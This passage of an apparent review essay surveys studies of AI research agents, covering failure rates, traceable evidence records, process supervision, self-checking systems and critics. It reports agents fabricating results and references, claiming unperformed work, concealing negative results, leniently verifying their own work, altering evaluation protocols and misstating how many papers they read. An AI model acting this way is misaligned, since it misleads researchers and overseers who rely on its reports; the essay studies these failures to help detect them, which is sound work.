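The model's labels matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time on 25 transcripts, and the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, so the model's labels are probably about as good as a person's. A transcript counts toward the 68% if the agent ignored even one result. If each transcript contains 20 results and the agent ignores each with a probability of 5.5%, about 68% of transcripts will contain an ignored result. With 40 results per transcript, about 90% will. Agents could therefore use most of their evidence and still produce the 68% figure, which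 would rise in longer runs even if their reasoning stayed the same.

Some ignored results are also harmless, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often (in 82% of transcripts) on tasks with a known procedure, where they performed best, and least often (60%) on tasks that required hypotheses. The study has no transcripts from human scientists for comparison, and a model may use a result without mentioning it.

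An experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence that, on some tasks, agents cannot finish the reasoning themselves even when given a good start. The researchers inserted steps from an earlier successful run into an agent's context. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two such steps raised the success rate. When agents had to identify ions or molecules, or plan a chemical synthesis, they improved only after receiving nearly the whole successful run.

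Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model matters far more than the scaffold. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from separate test questions, then used these estimates to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. However, the two scaffolds differed mainly in format. One had the model write its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, while the other used structured requests. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a scaffold that gives the agent new information or forces it to check its work.

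They also argue that the way these agents reason cannot justify the knowledge they produce. This matters most where no independent check, such as Lean's check of a proof, can justify a result instead.

### Papers that don't match the work behind them

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers at about $9 per paper. The agents were Claude Code running on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. The researchers then compared every paper with its code and logs.

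| Agent | Paper contradicts its code or results | Fabricated references | Experiments too limited | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 6.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 13.0 hours |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 4.1 hours |

Codex was the most honest, partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper and often called the result a pilot study. Kimi Code planned 13.2 and sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. It left part of its compute budget unused, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the fabrication.

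An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts missed most of this. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for human papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) in 2025. The gap between those two groups was only 0.25 points in the automated reviewer's scores, compared with 1.52 in human reviewers' scores. This comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Zhang and colleagues also treated the automated reviews as pass-or-fail verdicts, and 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones passed. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a pass from this reviewer raises the chance that a paper is good enough for the conference from 32% to only 41%.

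When the three agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of failures. They built 100 tasks from published research, ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on each, and had another AI agent inspect the files from all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. It found an average of 16 per run. In 78% of runs, the report overclaimed or concealed negative results, and in 72% the code didn't match the method described. Engineering faults such as crashes made up only 8% of the failures.

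The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a critical flaw in its own work, wrote it down and reported the conclusion anyway. This figure depends on the accuracy of the AI judge. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, about 85% of the failures the judge reported were real, and it found 81% of those the experts had found. Fei and colleagues are also less confident about the group of failures that includes this one, because identifying them takes more judgement than spotting a mismatch between two files. Even so, if the figure is roughly right, many runs need a rule that the agent can't submit the report until it has fixed the flaw or changed the conclusion. They don't need a better critic, because the agent had already found the flaw.

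Stronger models invent results less often, but they still make unsupported claims. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max, whereas unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. As models improve, checking that the references exist and the numbers appear in the logs will therefore catch a smaller share of the errors. A reader also has to check that the experiment tests the claim.

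More recent agents have the same problems. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, almost all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their papers and to state what a successful one must contain. Nine agents received these conditions in advance and had no time limit. None of their 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't.

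GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. A paper fails if it misses a single item, so the pass counts make the typical paper look worse than it is. If 90% of the items were enough, the top three agents would pass on 13, 9 and 9 papers, but the other six would still pass on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have biased the results towards its own papers.

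The researchers read the transcripts of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then built its completion check from that program's list instead of its original plan, so the check missed the four experiments it had never scheduled and reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

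In a smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and graders who have already answered a question their own way may undervalue other approaches. But six days is far longer than most of the runs described above, so the result is evidence that more time alone doesn't fix the problem.

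### Parallel and sequential search for trading signals

Extra iterations clearly helped in *From Search to Research*, which gave nine models 50 hypotheses from reports on Chinese shares. An agent turned each hypothesis into a factor (a formula for ranking shares) and revised it over ten iterations using prices from 2013 to June 2024. After each iteration, the researchers froze the current formula and scored it on held-out prices from July 2024 to July 2026.

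The score is

100 × (S / 2.66) × min(1, M/0.9) × min(1, A/4).

S is the average Sharpe ratio after trading costs, which is a portfolio's return divided by its volatility. M measures how consistently higher-ranked shares earned higher returns. A is an AI auditor's average rating, from 0 to 5, of how faithfully the formula follows the assigned hypothesis. The reference value of 2.66 is the Sharpe ratio that Claude Opus 5 reached after ten iterations. The table shows five of the nine models.

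| Model | Score after 3 | Score after 6 | Score after 10 | Fidelity after 3 | Fidelity after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.45 | 87.69 | 92.50 | 4.04 | 3.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.15 | 83.12 | 92.65 | 4.24 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.35 | 73.51 | 83.44 | 4.32 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.30 | 46.65 | 51.06 | 3.74 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.89 | 33.54 | 33.46 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

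All nine models scored higher after ten iterations than after three. More iterations also let a cheaper model overtake a more expensive one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 83.44 after ten iterations, which cost 3.25 yuan per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.45 after three, which cost 53.03 yuan per task.

Fidelity to the hypothesis fell in eight of the nine models, so part of the higher return came from formulas that tested the original idea less directly. For Claude Opus 5, the loss of fidelity accounts for the whole difference between its final score and 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the exception. Its score stayed flat after the sixth iteration because better fidelity offset a fall in its Sharpe ratio from 1.17 to 1.05. It is hard to tell when fidelity began to fall in the other models, because seven of the nine have the same ratings after six iterations as after three. This is surprising if the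 auditor rated each formula afresh.

The researchers also compared one search of ten iterations with five independent searches of two iterations each. From the five parallel searches, they kept the candidate that did best on the earlier prices.

| Model | One search of ten iterations | Five searches of two iterations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.44 | 89.80 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 67.97 | 73.00 |
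| MiniMax-M3 | 55.99 | 61.57 |

Parallel search scored best with all three models. The paper attributes this to broader exploration, but fidelity to the hypothesis also contributed. The parallel scores match what the Sharpe ratios alone would give, so those formulas lost no points for departing from the hypothesis. With MiniMax-M3, parallel search raised the Sharpe ratio by less than 2%, and about 4.5 of the 5.6 extra points came from avoiding the fidelity penalty. A search of two iterations has less opportunity to drift from the hypothesis.

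The comparison holds the number of iterations constant but not the cost. For these models, the first three iterations took 44% to 51% of the cost of all ten. If two iterations cost two thirds as much as three, the five short searches would cost roughly 50% to 70% more than the long one. Parallel search also suits this task because two iterations are enough to produce a complete formula, and the best of the five formulas can be chosen by backtest. Neither is true of a long calculation or a study whose later experiments depend on earlier ones.

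### Why longer runs can look useless

In *Into the Unknown*, longer runs weren't associated with better submissions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a median running time of 19.5 hours and met 52% of the items on the scientists' scientific rubrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a median of 2.9 hours and met 75%. Lee and colleagues measure the relationship with Somers' D, which is the share of pairs of runs in which the longer run did better minus the share in which it did worse. For different agents on the same paper, D was −0.32, so the longer run did worse in about 66% of pairs if there were no ties. For runs by the same agent on different papers, D was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.14.

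These comparisons are observational because the agents decided when to stop. The result across agents is negative mostly because some of the weaker models were also slow. Comparing each agent only with itself removes that problem, but a hard paper can make a run longer and its score lower, which could hide a benefit from the extra time. Measuring the effect of time requires running the same agent on the same tasks with different time limits.

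In ordinary runs of *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that writes research proposals, proposals that used more compute scored no higher. But a later test ran the system on a fixed set of 40 papers and changed only the number of turns allowed. Between the lowest and highest limits, the average score rose from 0.290 to 0.465, and the share of runs that produced a valid proposal rose from 60% to 100%. If failed runs count as zero, the valid proposals averaged 0.48 with the low limit and 0.47 with the high one. The extra turns therefore helped the system finish, with no sign that they improved the finished proposals, although the additional proposals may have concerned harder papers.

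An observational comparison can also make compute look more useful than it is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs by the same coding agent with the same model. Runs that used more of their budget tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.55 over 312 runs). The paper warns that an agent may continue because its search is going well, in which case success causes the longer run.

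### Compute lost to repeated mistakes

Agents can also waste the time they have. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied AIDE and ML-Master, two open-source agents that build prediction models from tables of data. Both search a tree of programs in which each branch revises an earlier one. When a program crashes, only the branch that repairs it receives the error, so other branches repeat the mistake.

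The researchers added a shared record of errors. After each crash, the software stores a short description of the error, the repairs that failed and any that worked, then adds this information to later prompts. If one branch crashes because a library no longer accepts a certain argument, the other branches can avoid the same error. The researchers kept the model (GPT-5-mini) and the two-hour limit the same, and ran each version of each agent ten times on each of nine tasks.

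| AIDE | Without shared record | With shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated encounters with known bugs | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that ran without an error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Runs in the top 10% of human entries | 22 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

ML-Master went from 18 to 29 runs in the top 10%. The gains were uneven, and for each agent most of the increase seems to come from a single task on which the original version had won no medals. A shared record gives the model information that it lacked, while the two scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared differed mostly in format, so the result need not conflict with the 1.5% they attribute to scaffolds. Their experiment with inserted steps also found that a little information helped on tasks with a known procedure, and building a prediction model is largely such a task.

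The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that such comparisons need equal budgets. It cites work in which web agents with added memory rarely beat a plain agent given the same number of tokens. Au and colleagues gave both versions the same running time, which is a fairer test than most, but the two may have used different numbers of tokens.

Even with a shared record, agents don't respond to everything in their context. When the researchers inserted misleading results from a preliminary data analysis, the agents tended to ignore them. The agents also ran such analyses themselves but didn't use the results to choose a model. Ignoring evidence in this setting wastes compute as well as reducing accuracy.

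An agent can also identify its main problem and then work on something else. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study was scored on its average improvement over a published reference across six related problems. One problem scored −12.1, while the others scored between −2.4 and 0.9. The agent named it as the dominant problem, made one unsuccessful attempt at it, and then raised another score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, whereas reducing the largest deficit by a tenth would have added 0.20.

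### Feedback, the model and the score

The benefit of extra time depends partly on whether the agent can use it to get feedback. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to adapt existing tasks into new ones that are suitably difficult for a given target model. Kimi K3 scored higher on all three sets of tasks with 180 minutes than with 45. The agent has to run the target model to find out how often it passes a draft task, and the longer limit left time to do this and adjust the draft. A backtest gives similar feedback after every revision of a factor. But about half of the projects in *Into the Unknown* have no single measure to improve, so the agent must first decide which experiment would answer the question.

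The model determines how well the agent uses that feedback. In the factor study, the stronger models changed how they measured an idea when the tests contradicted it, while the weaker ones often kept adjusting time windows and thresholds. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.7-Plus also exchanged their work after three iterations in some runs. With the ordinary runs, this gives four combinations of starting and finishing model.

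| First three iterations | GLM-5.3 did the last seven | Qwen3.7-Plus did the last seven |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 92.65 | 76.41 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 72.28 | 51.06 |

Using the stronger model for the first three iterations added 20 to 25 points, and using it for the last seven added 16 to 21, so the early iterations mattered slightly more. This is a reason to use a strong model, or several independent starts, before making runs longer.

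Finally, the studies score different things. A held-out Sharpe ratio can register a small improvement in a formula even if the agent doesn't accurately report how it found the improvement. The rubrics in *Into the Unknown* also cover the plan, logs, comparisons and claims in the paper. Extra experiments may improve the science, but each one adds results that the agent has to record and report correctly. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on faster processors, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that compute wasn't the bottleneck. But Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, so it may have had little use for the extra speed. The test doesn't show what would have happened if Codex had been required to run the larger studies that its reviewers found missing.

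## Records and structures that make a long inquiry traceable

Many of the errors in complete research runs are mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. To find them, a reader has to trace the paper's statements to the code, data or sources that support them, and a long run leaves an enormous amount of material. Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, executes about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers per run. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Kosmos* that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. At that pace, repeating the reading and the 166 analyses of an average run would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work.

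### From a sentence to its evidence

A reader who doubts a sentence in the report needs only the evidence for it, any contrary evidence the agent found, and the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary log doesn't provide this, because it lists the agent's queries, the papers it retrieved and the code it ran without connecting them to particular claims. Rerunning the agent doesn't help much, because the model may make different choices the second time. The paper proposes measuring how many claims have linked evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether the report discloses contradictions, and how much effort an audit takes.

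Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, came from the nonprofit lab Ought, which around 2021 built a tool that displayed every step of a language model's work. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that going through the steps in order turned out to be an inefficient way to find mistakes. She recommends independent checks, such as testing whether the findings are logically consistent and how much they change when an input changes.

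Links from claims to evidence also let a reader audit a sample of the claims. If 5 of a report's 100 claims are wrong, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one error. The reader has to draw the sample, since an agent could pick the claims it had supported best.

### Process supervision and factored cognition

Process supervision means judging or rewarding the steps of an AI system's work, not only its final answer. Ought began studying it before language models could do the work. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Byun describes experiments from 2018 and 2019 in which people played the part of very capable AI systems. One person read a long text, and another person who had read much less of it had to evaluate the first person's work. A user who has read five papers is in the same position as that evaluator when the agent has read 1,500.

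Ought approached this problem with factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small ones that someone can answer and check without seeing the whole problem. A comment on *The plan for Elicit* gives a scheme for "How does X affect Y?" The system looks for an intermediate step Z that carries the whole effect, estimates the effect of X on Z and of Z on Y, and combines the two. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and a 10-point reduction prevents a quarter of strokes. The drug should then prevent a quarter of strokes, and a reviewer can check each number separately. But if the drug also causes bleeding in the brain, both numbers can be right and the conclusion wrong, because part of the drug's effect on strokes doesn't go through blood pressure. A reviewer therefore has to check how the question was split as well as the answers to its parts.

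Ought's *Elicit*, a post on the lab's plans, claims that supervising the process produces better reasoning in the short run and safer AI systems in the long run. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller argues more specifically that users can test a program an agent has written, but can trust an agent's report that no paper refutes a claim only if the agent followed a procedure that would have found such a paper.

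He also describes an informal test in which Elicit's staff told several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had read. He says the agents replied that they had analysed fewer than 100. He gives no counts, and Elicit competes with these products, so the anecdote is an example of the failure but does not show how common it is.

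Stuhlmüller attributes the behaviour to training on outcomes. A judge who sees only the final report may give the same mark to an agent that read 100 papers and one that read 20 but wrote as if it had read them all. He guesses that AI companies now score outputs with detailed rubrics but rarely check whether the process should lead to the right answer. The benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* uses 19,020 rubric criteria, an average of 25 per task, because many tasks in the life sciences can't be graded on the final answer alone. Such criteria are better suited to detecting a missing consideration than to detecting that an agent skipped work it describes.

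### Elicit's restricted language

Elicit's response is to have the agent write a program that calls other agents to do the reasoning. For a question about liver damage, the program might work as follows:

1. For each of 10,000 papers, ask a model whether the study tested the drug in people.
2. For each study that did, extract the dose, the number of patients and the number with liver damage.
3. Put the results in a table and calculate the rate of liver damage at each dose.

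Ordinary software then runs the program, so document 9,999 gets the same treatment as document 5. An agent that worked through the documents in one long conversation could start skimming or stop early. Byun claims no other model can guarantee this uniform treatment, although Stuhlmüller says in the same interview that Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties.

Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes a research assistant in which one component writes a plan in a deliberately Turing-incomplete language, another interprets the plan, and a set of models carries out the individual tasks. A Turing-incomplete language can't express every possible computation. Designers usually restrict it by leaving out loops without a fixed limit, so every program finishes and a reader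 can more easily tell in advance what a program can do.

The software guarantees that each call runs, but the model can still answer wrongly. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 papers are relevant and the screening step is right 95% of the time for relevant and irrelevant papers alike. It would keep 190 relevant papers and 490 irrelevant ones. A badly worded question causes the same mistake throughout the collection, but the user can correct it in one place and rerun it on every paper. That is much harder when an agent has made thousands of separate judgements in a conversation. The agent can still bias the result by writing a screening question that excludes inconvenient studies, but a reader can find that question in the program.

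Elicit reports that its Research Agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations on BioDecisionBench, a benchmark Elicit built, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting. *BioDecisionBench* describes 40 tasks based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences, from choosing a drug target to designing clinical trials. The score measures whether an answer raises the key considerations, so an answer can raise them all and still recommend the wrong drug. Crediting the 7.9-point difference to Elicit's software would require running the same model with and without that software, preferably on tasks written by someone outside Elicit.

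### How a knowledge state handles a retraction

A program records what the agent did. The agent also needs a record of what it has concluded, such as the knowledge state that Elicit describes. The record's links between claims and evidence matter when a source turns out to be wrong. Suppose an agent is studying a blood-pressure drug, and a journal retracts trial A.

| Claim | What it rests on | After the retraction |
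|---|---|---|
| 1. The drug lowers blood pressure | Trial A or trial B | Still supported, but only by trial B |
| 2. The effect lasts for two years | Trial A | Unsupported |
| 3. Two years of treatment prevents strokes | Claim 2, together with a study linking lower blood pressure to fewer strokes | Missing a necessary premise |

Claim 3 doesn't cite trial A. In an ordinary report, its only citation might be the study of strokes, which is still valid, so a reader who searched for trial A would miss the problem. With a knowledge state, software can follow the links from trial A and flag all three claims. The record must show whether a claim needs only one of its premises or all of them, because a check that looked for any path from claim 3 to a valid source would find the study of strokes and pass the claim. Losing support doesn't make a claim false. The effect may well last two years, so the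 agent should move claims 2 and 3 to its list of open questions and look for other evidence.

The agent should keep the old versions too. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a research record modelled on Git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code. A correction creates a new entry that supersedes the old one without deleting it, and failed experiments stay in the history. A reader can therefore see that the agent once accepted claim 2 and why it no longer does. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) similarly describes a record of which model version drafted each part of an argument and which person approved it.

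Luo separates three checks on a record. One traces the links from claims to evidence, another confirms that the record contains everything needed to rerun the work, and the strictest also requires records of review and reproduction. He stresses that a record can pass an integrity check even if the science is wrong. Experiments that nobody recorded also can't be recovered, and anyone with direct access to the stored files could get around the rule against overwriting.

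*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the links while the agent analyses data. The software automatically tracks which variables go into each calculation. The agent then attaches a plain-language claim to a result, or derives a new claim from earlier ones and states its reasoning. The software rejects claims attached to results that don't exist, but it accepts misleading descriptions of real results. For example, if revenue grew by 12.3%, the agent could label that figure as profit growth, and a reviewer would have to catch the error.

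An evaluator could recover support for 87.61% of the claims made by the small model VeriGraph-8B, compared with 78.52% for the best ordinary agent, which used GPT-5.4. VeriGraph-8B averaged 73.68 across four benchmarks, about the same as an ordinary agent with Claude 4.5 Opus (73.22), so keeping the graph didn't prevent competitive performance overall. The results are less encouraging for open-ended writing. On the benchmark that asks for research reports, VeriGraph-8B scored 3.31 for content, while an ordinary agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.55.

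Elicit is working on records that would not only store claims but also let an agent predict what will happen and estimate what a different treatment would have done. Stuhlmüller calls these world models. He told The Cognitive Revolution about a search he ran for a friend with cancer, which left about 5,000 relevant papers after filtering. He doubts that a model could reason coherently about that many at once. A disease mechanism might need a graph of causes, while a revenue forecast might need a spreadsheet. The hard part is keeping these representations consistent, so that the answer doesn't depend on which one the model consults, and Stuhlmüller says Elicit hasn't solved this.

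### Kosmos and the accuracy of its statements

Kosmos coordinates its agents through what its developers call a structured world model. A run lasts up to 12 hours. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks, with some agents searching the literature and others analysing data. It adds summaries of the results to the world model, which it then uses to choose the next tasks. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or a notebook containing the agent's code, so a reader can check the original work without relying on the summaries.

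Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to evaluate 102 statements from three reports. The scientists tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it in the literature. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
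| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate in its interpretations, which are also the statements that links help readers check least. A reader can follow a link from a number to the code that produced it, but even after opening every source for an interpretation, they still have to judge whether it follows. Mitchener and colleagues think many of the errors in interpretation arose because Kosmos treated statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. With only 19 interpretations in the sample, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 77%.

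The evaluators didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so the audit measured whether the statements were true but not how often the cited evidence supported them. Edison Scientific also chose the three reports, which it described as representative.

A discovery in a Kosmos report typically includes 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of the 25 would be wrong. An expert can use the links to see where to look, but still has to find those five. Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

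The evidence on longer runs is favourable but subjective. Seven academic groups working with the developers estimated that a run of 20 cycles did work that would have taken them about six months, roughly twice their estimate for five cycles. They also reported a larger number of valuable findings as the run continued, but they didn't count false ones. In one study of proteins in Alzheimer's disease, the team continued to 35 cycles with a shared record, but found that the discoveries reported after eight cycles formed a more cohesive narrative. They rewrote the titles and summaries of those discoveries by hand and used them to guide the final report, which drew on all 35 cycles.

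### Systems that check their own links

Several 2026 systems check the links before they release a paper. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, state what counts as evidence for each kind of claim:

- A citation must refer to a real work whose content matches the description.
- A number must come from a recorded output.
- A description of a method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from other supported claims.

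ScientistOne tags every factual claim in its outline with a source. Ordinary code checks that the source exists and that the reported scores match, and a model looks for overclaims and contradictions. After writing the paper, the system checks the claims again, because paraphrasing can introduce errors.

Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers from five systems, including their own, ScientistOne. In the worst of the other systems, 21% of references didn't exist, and only 42% of papers reported a score that the auditors could reproduce. None of ScientistOne's 337 references were invented, its scores were reproducible in all 12 papers where the audit could test them, and the method matched the code in 14 of 15 papers. The team designed ScientistOne to meet the audit's standard, so these results are good evidence that an agent can pass such checks when its developers build them in. The audit doesn't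 check whether conclusions follow from the evidence, which is where Kosmos was weakest.

*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) uses a central file to carry hypotheses, test results, failures and pointers to evidence from one stage of research to the next. A hypothesis can't advance until it passes the required tests. A separate controller reads the file and decides what happens next, so the agent running the experiments doesn't make that decision from a long conversation. After each experiment, a detector looks for made-up data and results written directly into the code.

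On ten machine-learning tasks, YouRA's papers scored higher overall than those of two other systems with each of three underlying models. Judges preferred YouRA's paper to AI Scientist-v2's in 55 of 120 comparisons and AI Scientist-v2's in 27, with 38 ties. Because the comparisons cover only ten tasks, they are weaker evidence than 120 independent comparisons would be. Removing the central file or the controller lowered the overall score, which supports the idea that a persistent record improves the research. However, the score doesn't measure how easily a reader can trace the research.

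### Certificates of reasoning

If a reader can't inspect the whole process, the agent can attach something to its answer that lets the reader check the reasoning. Stuhlmüller calls this a certificate of reasoning. A formal proof is the clearest example, but he considers the idea underdeveloped in less exact fields.

One possible certificate reports how the conclusion changes when an input changes. Suppose an agent averages five trials of equal size, which found reductions in blood pressure of 12, 2, 1, 1 and −1 points. The average is 3. Removing the trial that found 12 lowers it to 0.75, while removing any other trial gives an average between 3.25 and 4, so the reader knows which trial to examine first. An agent with a large budget can repeat this test for every source and every major assumption. Software should choose the variations, because an agent that chose them could omit the ones that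 undermine its conclusion.

The search log is the certificate for a claim of absence. The reader can look for gaps in it, such as a missing synonym, and run a few extra searches. A record of tool calls serves the same purpose for other work. Stuhlmüller gives the example of a model that summarises a new paper after opening only some of its sections. If the record shows that the model never opened the methods section, the reader knows that its judgement of the methods isn't based on reading them.

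Tool calls are stronger evidence of what a model did than its written reasoning, because the software that runs the tools can log them independently. A model that opened only 20 papers can still write "I compared all 100 papers", but a log it has no permission to edit will show requests for only 20 files. The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the answer, and some companies don't show it to users.

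The log is stronger evidence of what an agent skipped than of what it understood. If the agent never opened a file, it can't have used that file in the run, though it may remember the content from training. It may also have opened a file and ignored it. Agents in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues often ignored their own results. The reader also needs an independent plan to compare with the log. Claude Fable 5 accurately reported completing all 41 runs on its own list, but the list left out four planned experiments.

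A full record can also reveal changes that can't be seen in the results. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that its agent changed the evaluation protocol in some experiments, and that nobody could have known this from the reported numbers alone. A list of edits to the evaluation code would have shown an auditor where to look.

### Will better models make the scaffolding unnecessary?

Developers often build software around a model to compensate for a weakness, and the next model makes that software unnecessary. This fits the AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which use more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Elicit's program-writing agent might also become unnecessary once models reliably read all 100 papers without a program to ensure it.

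*The Agentic Scientist* provides some evidence for this view. It reports 70 research campaigns on five tasks, with 14 combinations of model and surrounding software. AI reviewers tended to rate manuscripts from newer models more highly, but there were no consistent differences between kinds of software running the same model. YouRA's results point the other way, because its advantage didn't disappear with a newer model. Its lead over the better of the two rival systems was 0.58 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.17 with Opus 4.5 and 0.63 with the newer Sonnet 4.6, though ten tasks are too few to establish a trend.

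Stuhlmüller expects models to absorb software for completing tasks before they absorb software that makes their reasoning trustworthy, because companies train mainly on outcomes. He adds that this is hard to predict and that companies could start training on process tomorrow. Anthropic's workflow feature suggests that AI companies may also build structures like Elicit's into their own products, which would weaken Elicit's commercial advantage but spread its method.

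Even with better models, readers can't tell from a report alone how much of the work the agent did, because an agent that always reads all 100 papers and one that reads 20 and invents the rest can produce the same report. Tests with known answers can measure how often an agent finds a refutation when one exists, and a good enough result may persuade users to stop checking. But whenever the agent reports that it found no refutation, users would still need the search log to tell whether it followed the same procedure as in the tests.

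## Checking by critics, debate, proof and replication

A good record lets a reader trace a claim to its evidence, but the claim may still be false, so developers can use part of a growing budget to test it. Passing a test is stronger evidence when the test is more independent of the agent that made the claim. A critic that runs on the same model is less independent because it has the same training and often reads the same context. Debate at least gives the critic a reason to disagree. A proof checker applies fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement, and a new experiment brings in data the agent has never seen.

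### Critics and the falsification-first standard

Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard, under which each claim an agent makes without running experiments should come with the best attempt to refute it. After finishing an analysis, the agent should act as its critic by suggesting other explanations and running checks that would contradict the conclusion if the result came from confounding, biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. For example, an agent might claim that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression. Healthy people may spend more time in the sun, so the critic could check whether the association disappears among people who spend equal time outdoors.

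Their argument is about cost. Researchers already knew that they should try to refute their own results, but a serious attempt took time that they could have spent writing the paper. An agent that produces analyses for almost nothing can attempt refutations for almost nothing too, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. Fa and Culjak also want journals to require a runnable copy of each analysis and to encourage reviewers to have agents attack its main claim. Reading the manuscript alone isn't enough, as the over-generous automated reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' study showed. (POPPER already automates attempts at refutation, but only with existing data.)

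A critic that shares the author's blind spots adds little, however. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a critic finds the flaw in 80% of false claims and never rejects a true one. If the critic finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true rises to 83%. If a second, independent critic also finds nothing, it rises to 96%. But if 15% of false claims have flaws that no critic of this kind can detect, two critics raise it only to 87%, and adding more barely changes it.

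*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialised agents that writes papers on machine-learning theory. When the agents working on theory and those running experiments shared too much context early on, both groups settled on the same framing and picked up each other's blind spots. Their results agreed more closely but were weaker. The developers now let the two groups exchange information only at set points. They also found that agents debating a research plan needed competing goals, such as mathematical rigour for one and usefulness to practitioners for another. The developers observed these effects but did not measure them. Still, their observations suggest giving a critic the claim, data and code without the reasoning behind the claim.

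The critic should also raise objections that someone else can check, because a critic that says only that a proof is wrong may itself be mistaken. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to compare a written proof with its formal version. In under four minutes, the model named an equation and the lines of code that differed from it. The researchers had told it that they suspected a mismatch, which invites agreement, but its answer was specific enough to check by hand.

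### Debate

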